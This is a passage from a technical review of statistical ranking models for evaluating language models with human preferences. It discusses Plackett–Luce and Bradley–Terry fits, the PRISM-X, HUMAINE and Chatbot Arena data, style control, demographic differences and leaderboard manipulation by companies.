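Full rankings also allow a more direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because they contain choices from sets of different sizes. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) shows that if every stage of a ranking follows the same choice model, and that model satisfies Luce's axiom, the ranking follows a Plackett–Luce model. The odds of picking one system over another should therefore be the same at every stage where both are available. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020) turns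 this into a diagnostic that checks each pair of items stage by stage.

Allison and Christakis give a version that runs in ordinary statistical software. They let each item have one utility in the early stages and another in the late ones, then test whether the two sets differ. They applied it to 413 doctors who had ranked eight forms of life support by how willing they would be to withdraw them. The early and late utilities clearly differed (p < 0.0001), but their standard deviation fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. The doctors' relative preferences seemed to change between stages without becoming much noisier. In such a case, Allison and Christakis see little danger in keeping the lower ranks, because discarding them can waste a lot of information. If the lower ranks look careless, they suggest treating them as ties.

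Testing becomes much harder as the number of systems grows. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved that the number of choices needed for a test able to detect any violation grows at least as fast as √*d*, where *d* is the total size of all the choice sets tested. Four systems form one set of four, four sets of three and six pairs, so *d* = 4 + 12 + 12 = 28 and √*d* is about 5. For all possible choice sets drawn from 20 systems, *d* is about 10.5 million and √*d* is about 3,200, though testing only pairs reduces √*d* to about 19. The theorem gives a rate of growth, not a sample size, but it suggests that a general test is much more realistic for PRISM-X than for a large leaderboard.

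Seshadri and Ugander also review the older tests of independence, which used single choices. In simulations by other researchers, these tests often rejected independence when it was true and often missed violations, even with very large samples. A test that compared the stages of full rankings did better in Yan and Yoo's simulations. It rejected a correct Plackett–Luce model about 5% of the time, as intended, and usually detected a wrong noise distribution once there were several hundred rankings.

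Another approach is to fit a richer model and see whether it predicts new rankings better. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, let the appeal of each item depend on its rivals. The probability of picking item *x* from a set *S* is proportional to

exp(sum of *u*(*x*, *z*) over every other item *z* in *S*)

where *u*(*x*, *z*) is the effect of *z*'s presence on *x*. If each rival affects all the other items equally, this reduces to the Plackett–Luce model. Otherwise, the presence of one tuned model could hurt the other more than it hurts the base model.

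On data from elections, sushi preferences, NASCAR races and search engines, the richer model predicted held-out rankings better than the Plackett–Luce model did. The two predicted the top item about equally well, and the improvement came at lower ranks. Looking only at first places may therefore miss the Plackett–Luce model's failures at those ranks. The full version of the richer model has *n*(*n* − 1) of these effects for *n* items, or 12 for four models. That is manageable with 1,850 rankings, but a study the size of NARRA-Gym would have 72 effects to estimate from 80 evaluations.

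### Proportional hazards

The race between alarm clocks in the first section leads to another way of checking the model. Those clocks rang at constant average rates, but only their order matters, so the result is the same if all the clocks speed up or slow down together. The Plackett–Luce model needs only the ratio between any two clocks' rates to stay fixed throughout the race. Statisticians who study survival times call this proportional hazards, where a hazard is the rate at which an event happens to those it has not yet happened to:

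hazard of A at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × w(A)

All the systems share the baseline *h*₀(*t*). Allison and Christakis used this equivalence to fit rankings with software for the Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics. They gave each respondent a separate baseline, so differences in strictness between respondents cancel out.

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, argues that people who train AI systems on human preferences assume proportional hazards without realising it. Under this assumption, the proportion of A's clocks still silent at time *t* equals the baseline proportion raised to the power w(A), so the curves for two systems cannot cross. But they would cross if half the raters loved one system's replies and half hated them, so that its clock tended to ring either very early or very late, while everyone found another system's replies acceptable.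 Nagpal concludes that the Plackett–Luce model will probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects, which made up one of the four PRISM-X domains.

(Time has to run from the best item to the worst for the two models to match. Nagpal's formulas run from low utility to high, which for three or more items gives the worst-first model that the first section contrasted with Plackett–Luce.)

An analyst can't learn the baseline hazard from rankings, but ratings can help. In PRISM-X, an analyst could treat a rating's distance below 100 as the waiting time *t* and calculate *S*(*t*), the proportion of a model's conversations rated more than *t* points below 100. If hazards are proportional, the curves of ln(−ln *S*(*t*)) for two models differ by a constant, which is their utility gap. The analyst would need to compare people who use the scale in similar ways, since mixing strict and lenient raters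 can distort the curves.

### Do people agree with themselves?

NARRA-Gym turned scores into rankings, which may differ from the rankings people would have given directly. PRISM-X participants gave both scores and rankings for the same conversations in the same session. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's preference ratings into an order and compared it with their ranking, using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones.

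The mean tau was 0.57, and the two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials. Without ties, a tau of 0.57 means people put nearly four in five pairs of models in the same order both times. Turning ratings into rankings therefore preserves the average order of the models but often changes an individual's ranking. NARRA-Gym's five-point scale could well do worse, because it forces ties that a 0–100 slider does not.

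Two rankings drawn at random from the fitted preference model have an expected tau of only about 0.04 and share a favourite about 26% of the time. People agreed with themselves far more than that, so most of the "noise" in the Plackett–Luce model must come from differences between people, topics and conversations, and much less of it from slips in recording a judgement. The small utility gaps do not mean that individual participants were nearly indifferent.

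Kirk and colleagues treat this self-consistency as a ceiling for predictions of individual rankings. The ceiling is only rough, because rating and ranking are different tasks, and people who ranked the same conversations twice might be more consistent.

### Simulated raters

The study also tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants. GPT-4o role-played each person, using their demographic details and their written descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked them. In another, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

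| Ranking source | Correlation with human worths | Mean tau with the person's ranking | Same favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | not reported | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Each of these high correlations is based on only four models, whose human worths fall into a high pair and a low pair. A simulator that gave both tuned models a worth of 0.3 and both untuned ones 0.2 would reach a correlation of 0.95. The version given the human conversations reversed the order of the two tuned models, although the human data barely separate them.

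As a baseline, suppose we ignored the profiles and conversations and predicted the overall human order for everyone. The fitted win rates imply a mean tau of about 0.18, and we would name the right favourite about 33% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly better than this baseline when it read the person's conversations. When it held its own conversations, it did worse on tau and no better on favourites. So a simulator can reproduce the worths while adding little or nothing to our knowledge of what a particular person prefers.

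GPT-4o was also strongly affected by presentation order. Positions were random, so if order had no effect, each position should get about 25% of first places. People gave the last position 28.6% and the other three between 23% and 24%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it gave the first position 44.9% and the last 7.2%. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring any one model, but the bias still adds noise to every ranking. In a study with a fixed order, it would distort the estimated worths.

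## HUMAINE: pairwise choices on five questions from a stratified public

HUMAINE measures some of the differences between people that the PRISM-X fits treated as noise. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran the study at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The study covers 28 language models and 23,404 people in the US and the UK.

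Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side. Every message went to both models, and the conversation had to last at least three turns (the median was six). The participant then chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions:

- Core task performance and reasoning: which model did the job better and reasoned more soundly.
- Communication style and presentation: which had the better language, tone and level of detail.
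- Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness: which handled the flow of the conversation better.
- Trust, ethics and safety: which seemed more reliable, transparent and safe.
- Overall winner: which was better, all things considered.

The study collected five answers for each of 23,978 comparisons, or 119,890 in total. Nearly everyone judged only one pair of models, so the study largely avoids the problem of repeated judgements by one person, which affects most of the other evaluations.

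Petrova and colleagues recruited participants for 22 overlapping groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each group had its own tournament, in which a version of TrueSkill selected pairs of models whose comparisons had uncertain outcomes. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, each of the 28 models appears about 143 times on average, which is too few to separate models with similar ratings within a group.

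### A skill, three adjustments and a tie parameter

A separate Bradley–Terry fit for each group would waste data, because a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three groups at once. Petrova and colleagues instead fit one hierarchical model to all the comparisons. On each question, every language model has a baseline skill θ and a small adjustment for each demographic group. Writing D(A) for the sum of A's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, A's advantage over B is

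η = θ(A) − θ(B) + (D(A) − D(B))/√3

The division by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. The outcomes then have probabilities in these proportions:

A wins : tie : B wins = e^η : ν : e^(−η)

This is Davidson's model from the section on fitting, with a separate tie parameter ν for each question. The odds of A winning rather than B are e^η/e^(−η), so their logarithm is 2η. A gap in skill is therefore half the corresponding gap in utility, and readers need to double it before using the win-rate formula from the first section.

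The model is hierarchical because it also estimates τ, the typical size of the adjustments for each demographic characteristic on each question. If many AI models show clear differences between age groups, τ for age grows and the fit allows larger age adjustments. If the differences look like chance, τ shrinks and pulls all the age adjustments towards zero. The prior for τ favours small differences, with a mean of 1/12 and only a 5% chance of a value above 0.25. This makes spurious findings about small groups less likely, but it may also understate real disagreement where data are scarce.

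The last step reweights the results to match census figures. Suppose a language model has an ethnicity adjustment of 0.06 among White raters and −0.02 in each of three other groups. These adjustments average zero when the groups count equally. If White people make up 80% of the population, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.044, which raises the model's skill by 0.044/√3 = 0.025. Because the adjustments add up, the calculation needs only each group's share of the population, not the share of every combination of age, ethnicity and politics. Reweighting cannot correct for other differences between Prolific's participants and the public. For example, people over 55 who take paid online studies may well be more comfortable with technology than others of their age.

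### One prediction in numbers

Suppose A's baseline skill on the overall question is 0.30 and B's is 0.10. For a particular older rater, A's adjustments are 0.15 higher than B's for age, 0.04 higher for ethnicity, and 0.02 lower for politics. These differences sum to 0.17, and dividing by √3 gives 0.098. Adding the baseline difference of 0.20 gives η = 0.298.

A tie parameter of 0.22 makes two equal models tie about 10% of the time, which is roughly the rate in the study. The weights are then 1.347 for A, 0.22 for a tie and 0.742 for B. Dividing each by their total of 2.309 gives a 58% chance that A wins, a 32% chance that B wins and a 10% chance of a tie. Among decisive answers, A wins 64% of the time, whereas mistaking η for a utility gap would give only 57%.

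For a younger rater with the same ethnicity and politics, if the age difference is −0.15, the advantage falls to 0.125 and A's chance of winning drops to 51%. If the older rater answers the trust question, where ties are far more common, ν has to be about 3.7. The older rater's advantage then gives A 23%, B 13% and a tie 64%, which leaves the odds between A and B unchanged.

The leaderboard turns these probabilities into points, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. A model's score is its expected total against the other 27 models, so the average score is 13.5. Like the early scores in machine translation, this total depends on which other models are included.

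### The leader and the ties

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions. On the overall question, it had a 95.6% probability of being the best model, which is the share of parameter sets drawn from the fitted statistical model in which it ranked first. This probability is conditional on the statistical model's assumptions. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by a group of closely matched models. These results are from one point in the study. By June 2026, it covered 51 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was fifth in one of the rankings in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*.

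Some models had much more uneven results. Grok 3 came second on core tasks but eighth on both communication and fluidity, while Magistral Medium came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust. Differences of this kind are hard to interpret without knowing how often people could tell the models apart:

| Question | Share of ties |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
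| Communication style and presentation | 17% to 20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

Fluidity falls between core tasks and communication. When two models are evenly matched, the information a comparison provides about their skill gap is proportional to the chance that the rater picks a winner. With the same number of raters, the standard error of a gap on trust is therefore about √(90/35) = 1.6 times as large as that of a gap on the overall question.

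The pairing method probably raised all these rates, since it tended to pair models of similar strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on the public voting site Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and the size of its winning margin was −0.575.

### What a tie on trust means

Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a blog post about an earlier stage of the study, suggests that the ties on trust may have occurred because the leading models had reached a similar standard of safety, or because the question didn't apply to many of the conversations. For example, someone who asks two chatbots for a soup recipe has little reason to judge one more ethical than the other.

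The conversation topics make the second explanation plausible. Health was the most common subject but accounted for only 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%, technology at 8.1% and cooking at 7.6%. In the later data, Prolific found that cases where the trust answer went against the overall choice were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion. People seem to distinguish between models on trust when they have a reason to, as with these subjects.

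Evidence from Chatbot Arena also suggests that ties depend partly on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label 3,000 votes by the difficulty and subjectivity of the user's request. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

The two explanations affect the scores differently. Suppose trust is relevant in 40% of conversations, and in those A wins 60%, B wins 30% and 10% are ties. Everyone answers "tie" in the rest. Over all conversations, A wins 24%, B wins 12% and 64% are ties. A still wins twice as often as B, so for this one pair Davidson's model recovers the right skill gap. But A's expected points fall from 0.65 to 0.56, which makes the models look more alike than they are when trust matters.

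With many pairs, the irrelevant ties can distort the skills too, because Davidson's formula predicts fewer ties as the gap between two models widens, while ties caused by the topic would stay equally common. Anyone could use the released data to test whether the tie rate on trust falls as models become less evenly matched, and whether it is lower for conversations about health or law. A fourth answer, "not applicable", would identify the irrelevant ties more directly. Petrova and colleagues propose designing conversations that raise sensitive or high-stakes issues, which would give people something to judge.

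### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average absolute difference between a model's rank within a demographic group and its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth respectively among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher as participants' age increased, and came first among older people in both countries.

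Some of this movement is due to chance, but the groups have similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should affect all three averages about equally. The larger figure for age therefore probably reflects a real difference.

Older participants also gave more ties on the overall question (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group). The hierarchical model has only one tie parameter per question, so it can fit these extra ties only by estimating smaller quality gaps between models for older people, even if the ties came from indecision. Some of the estimated age differences may therefore reflect how readily people choose a winner, as well as which models they like.

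The additive adjustments are another simplification, since they imply that being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates for combinations of characteristics. Departures from the additive pattern accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups, but the largest departure in the US was only 2.0 percentage points. In the UK it was 8.5 points, although some combinations there had very few comparisons. One had 26, which gives a tie rate near 11% a standard error of about 6 points. The check is also indirect, because two groups can have the same tie rate and prefer opposite models.

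### One utility for a divided public

Demographic adjustments capture only differences in preference that correlate with the recorded characteristics. Suppose 70% of raters prefer B by a utility gap of 1, the other 30% prefer A by a gap of 4, and age, ethnicity and politics don't predict which group a rater is in. A's average utility is then 0.5 higher than B's. But A wins 27% of comparisons in the first group and 98% in the second, or 48% overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B slightly ahead.

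More raters would not reveal the problem if each person judged the pair only once, because a population in which everybody was almost indifferent would produce the same 48%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per person is not enough to recover the population's average utility. HUMAINE's main dataset is very close to that case. Repeated comparisons by the same person would help, because a rater from the smaller group would choose A almost every time.

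The average utility isn't clearly the better target, though. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when raters differ in ways the model does not record, fitting one utility per item amounts to a Borda count, which orders items by how often they beat the alternatives. A Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of utilities does, and the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A large utility gap may also mean only that someone chooses very consistently.

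### Maximal lotteries

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed HUMAINE's data without assuming that each model has a single utility. They start from maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory. A lottery assigns each model a probability of being picked, and it is maximal if the picked model wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. A maximal lottery always exists, even if preferences form a cycle. If one model beats every other head to head, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two, which avoids the problem with copies in the translation contests.

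A maximal lottery can be very sensitive to the mix of voters, as an example from Khalaf and colleagues shows. Two groups of voters compare three models, with these win rates:

| Pair | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 beats model 3 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 80% | 80% |

If 51% of voters speak English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and the lottery always picks it. If only 49% do, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the overall results form a cycle. The lottery then picks models 1 and 3 with 49.5% probability each, and model 2 with 1%.

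Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate over a range of possible voter mixes. The range can be as narrow as the observed mix alone or as wide as every possible mix, including one made up entirely of a single group. With the widest range, the best lottery for this example picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of the time against any opponent in either group. Always picking model 1 would guarantee only 20%, which is its win rate against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

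For HUMAINE, they used a later release with 174,000 votes on 33 models. The vote count probably includes each of the five answers separately, as the original study's total of 119,890 does. They kept 15 models so that each group would have enough comparisons. They divided the voters into four ethnic groups and, in a separate analysis, into four political groups. They computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As they widened the range of voter mixes, the win rate improved in the ethnic groups where the lottery had done worst and fell modestly where it had done best. The lottery also spread its probability over more models.

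Khalaf and colleagues also report that many pairs of models had opposite winners in different groups, but some of these apparent reversals must be due to chance. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes spread over 105 pairs, or about 13 per pair. Even if 60% of a group prefers one model, a sample of 13 votes has a 23% chance of showing a majority for the other model.

### The case for a single score

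The sparse data are one reason to keep a single utility per model. With 15 models, a Bradley–Terry fit uses every comparison to estimate 14 free utilities, whereas a lottery relies on 105 separate win rates. The single score is also more stable. In the example above, the Bradley–Terry order is 1, 2, 3 for both voter mixes if each pair has the same number of votes. However, this order puts model 3 last in the second mix even though it narrowly beats model 1 there.

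Prolific reports that in the later HUMAINE data, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. Using the conversation, it could correctly predict about 66% of people's choices between models, and adding information about the rater barely helped. A single factor explained 65% of the variance across the five answers, so people mostly recorded a general preference for one model.

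Prolific concludes that people mostly agree about which reply is better when they pick a winner, but the evidence doesn't fully establish this. The remaining third of choices could reflect stable personal tastes that nobody has measured. Prolific acknowledges that it would need to give people the same comparisons twice to find out.

A small effect on individual choices can also greatly change group rankings. Suppose 55% of one half of the public prefers model A, but only 45% of the other half does. Which half someone belongs to explains only 1% of the variance in choices, yet each half has a different winner. Prolific found such shifts between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US, while Claude Opus and the GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

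The best way to summarize the results depends on how they will be used. Someone who must pick one model for the general public can reasonably use the pooled score. Someone who serves mainly older people should look at the scores for that group. A company that can offer several models has more use for a robust lottery, which identifies models that complement each other but does not rank the rest.

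### Judges who differ in reliability

Raters may also differ in how well they can tell good replies from bad ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a parameter for this to the Bradley–Terry model. All the judges in their study are language models, so their results do not show how well the method works with people. The probability that judge *k* prefers A to B is

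P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ*ₖ*(u(A) − u(B))))

where γ*ₖ* measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality. In one panel of eight judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. For a utility gap of 0.5, the least responsive judge would pick the better model 51% of the time, which is almost a coin toss, and the most responsive would do so 85% of the time. The fit therefore gives the second judge far more influence.

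In simulations with judges of varying reliability, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true values too rarely. More comparisons made this worse, because the estimates were biased and the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The new model's intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time.

Results on real data were more modest. Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge replies from Chatbot Arena and compared the rankings with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.996 with the reliability parameters and 0.970 without them. The new model moved GPT-4 from third to first, as in the human ranking, but GPT-4's score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, and the interval for each score was about 0.4 wide. In the panel of eight judges, the method raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However,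 the reference ranking came from applying the same method to the full dataset, which gave the method an advantage.

Researchers have built similar models for human crowd workers, including one for pairwise judgements of machine translations. HUMAINE's main dataset could not support a separate parameter for each person, because one comparison gives almost no information about a rater's reliability. The later data include 2,386 people with at least five comparisons, which might be enough for a hierarchical version that pulls each person's parameter towards the average.

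Such a model could also treat unusual taste as poor judgement. Xu and colleagues note that γ measures how well a judge discriminates according to the model's learned ranking, not whether the judge is correct. If most raters like warm, chatty replies, someone who consistently prefers terse ones will seem to choose almost at random or worse, and their answers will have little effect on the fit. This may be acceptable for a question with a right answer, such as which reply contains more factual errors. For communication style, it would give even less weight to people whose tastes the single utility already represents badly.

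## Chatbot Arena: millions of pairwise votes and scores by category

HUMAINE paid a balanced sample of the public to answer five questions about each pair of models. Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote and asks only one question. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena and took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

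### From votes to points

Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that an Elo rating never settles because each new result changes it. That is useful when players improve, but less so for models that stay the same after release. In December 2023 the site switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together.

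The fit is a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is whether the left model won. The fitted coefficients are the utilities. To make them look like chess ratings, the analyst multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. A gap of 400 points then means odds of ten to one:

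P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

In the November snapshot, the top two models had scores of 1,527 and 1,520. This 7-point gap gives the leader a 51% chance of winning a vote between them. The model in 15th place was 34 points behind the leader, which gives the leader only a 55% chance against it. A new model can therefore take first place even if voters choose it over the old leader only slightly more than half the time.

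Gaps this small take many votes to establish. Seven points is a utility gap of 0.040. With *n* decisive votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the gap is 2/√*n*, so it would take about 9,500 direct votes for the 95% interval to exclude zero, although votes against other opponents also narrow the interval.

Arena shows a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. In a small category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top-ranked model had only 179 votes and a score of 1,503 ± 47, so its rank spread ran from 1st to 38th.

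The spread is too cautious for comparing a single pair of models. If the two models have equal and independent standard errors, their intervals separate only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, although 2.8 would be enough to tell that one pair apart. The spread is not cautious enough for all the models together, because the 95% applies to each model separately. With 427 models, about 21 true scores should lie outside their intervals, so the spreads cannot all be right with 95% confidence.

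Arena excludes some votes from the regression. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a limit on repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity removes less than 4%. Arena also drops voters whose patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026 it has included votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

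New models can also get a provisional score before people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, on millions of past votes and uses its scores in place of human votes on the new model. For models released after the training data ended, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart. These results are good for a shortlist, but the method depends on voters' preferences staying roughly the same.

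### Categories sort prompts, and dimensions sort qualities

Arena publishes separate scores for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Each voter answers one question, and the site later sorts the votes by type of prompt. A creative writing score therefore measures overall preference among people who asked for creative writing, and a model could earn it with correct grammar, a pleasing layout or an original plot. The dimensions in NARRA-Gym and HUMAINE come from rubrics, on which a rater answers several questions about the same reply.

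The category labels are easy to mistake for ratings of the replies. One dataset released by Chatbot Arena has tags called "creativity" and "technical accuracy", but they describe what the prompt calls for, and nobody rated the replies on these qualities. For example, a request for five brand names combining Lego with writing a CV is tagged with domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy.

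Categories vary in size and overlap, since one prompt can have several tags. About a third of prompts count as "hard", but only 5.5% count as "expert". The definitions can also change. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category and applied the new rule to old votes as well. Coding scores published before and after that date are therefore based on partly different prompts.

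Category scores show whether a model's advantage depends on the task, which a rubric might miss. They cannot show why voters preferred the model. A company choosing a model for medical questions could use the medicine and healthcare category, but it would have to ask people to find out whether they trust the model's answers.

### Style control

Voters may prefer a reply because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measurements to the regression: the difference between the two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists. The logarithm of the odds that A wins becomes

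u(A) − u(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

where each *z* is a difference in style and each γ measures how much voters respond to it. For length, *z* is based on the difference divided by the total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) differ by 20/1,020 = 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60 = 0.33.

Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes, a lead of 35 points, and A's replies are always three times as long as B's, so *z* is 0.5. If the coefficient for length is 0.3, length accounts for 0.15 of A's utility lead, or 26 points, which leaves A with a lead of 9 points after style control.

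The regression estimates the length coefficient from battles in which the length difference varies. If models tend to do better when their replies are unusually long, it attributes the improvement to length. On the 2024 data, length had by far the largest effect of the four. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

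The adjusted score predicts what would happen if both replies had the same length and formatting. It is not a pure measure of substance. Li and colleagues note that a reply may be longer because it explains its reasoning step by step, which can also make it better. In that case, controlling for length also removes some of the effect of quality from the score. Style control also doesn't adjust for any aspect of style outside the four measurements, such as warmth or flattery.

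A single coefficient also applies to every model and every prompt on a leaderboard. In August 2025 the site's operators found that style affected votes on search results differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search. Randomised trials in which voters see the same answer at different lengths would give firmer evidence, and Li and colleagues planned such trials.

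### What happens when utilities do not add up

The Bradley–Terry model's assumption that score gaps add matters more on a site this large, because millions of votes reduce random error but not any error from the assumption. Frauen and colleagues warn that cyclic preferences can bias the ranking.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, all three get the same score. If the win rates stay the same but the site collects eight times as many votes on A versus B as on each of the other pairs, A's score is 58 points higher than B's, with C halfway between them.

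Arena pairs models unevenly, showing new and leading models more often. To compensate, it gives less weight to votes on common pairings, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) claims that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. In the example, reweighting makes the three scores equal again, but it also widens the intervals because a few votes on rare pairings get large weights. Reweighting also cannot update the votes for retired models, which come from earlier prompts and voters.

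Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a University of Michigan study that compared several rating systems. The study found the Bradley–Terry model accurate only when every AI model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Uneven numbers of comparisons alone don't bias a correct Bradley–Terry model very much, but they make new models' scores noisier and so more likely to reach the top by luck. The study found Glicko, a system used in e-sports, the most consistent.

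Near-duplicate models cause a problem that reweighting doesn't solve. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the cycle above, and every pair gets equal weight. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. B's score rises to 35 points above A's, although A still beats B 60% of the time. If gaps were additive, the copy would have no effect. Arena retires some older models when a newer one in the same series appears, which limits the problem, but the November leaderboard still listed many closely related models.

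The mix of prompts affects scores even without cycles. If A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts, A scores 14 points below B when coding makes up a fifth of the votes and 17 points above B when it makes up half. Arena said the converted chats it added in May 2026 had longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so scores could shift even though the models stayed the same.

### Private tests and deleted votes

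*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed proprietary models more often and retired fewer of them. By the paper's estimates, Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on more Arena data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts.

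Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such scores would be about 22 points too high on average, more than the gap between first and fifth place in the November snapshot.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected part of the criticism as unsupported by evidence. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models. This reasonably explains the uneven sampling, but those companies still receive more data. The 112% gain was measured on an automated test, so it may not carry over to human votes.

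Arena still lets companies test multiple versions of a model privately. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for scores inflated by luck, but companies still benefit from trying many versions and learning which one Arena's voters like best.

Jenny Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to change the top model. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and a fixed set of questions, was more robust. Changing its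 top model required removing 83 of 2,575 judgements.

Surprising results usually affect a Bradley–Terry score the most, because the score is set so that a model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Deleting a loss to an opponent the model should beat 95% of the time removes 0.95 expected wins, while deleting a loss to an equally rated opponent removes only 0.5.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because two votes can change the winner only if the top models are almost tied, which overlapping intervals would already show. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the winner. Still, the result shows that first place can depend on choices too small for anyone to notice. Arena's routine filter for repeated prompts removes a share of votes almost 3,000 times as large as those two votes.

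### Ranks that depend on the prompt

Arena's categories require a separate fit for each group of prompts. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, put the prompt into a single model instead. The utility of model *i* for a prompt with characteristics *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on is

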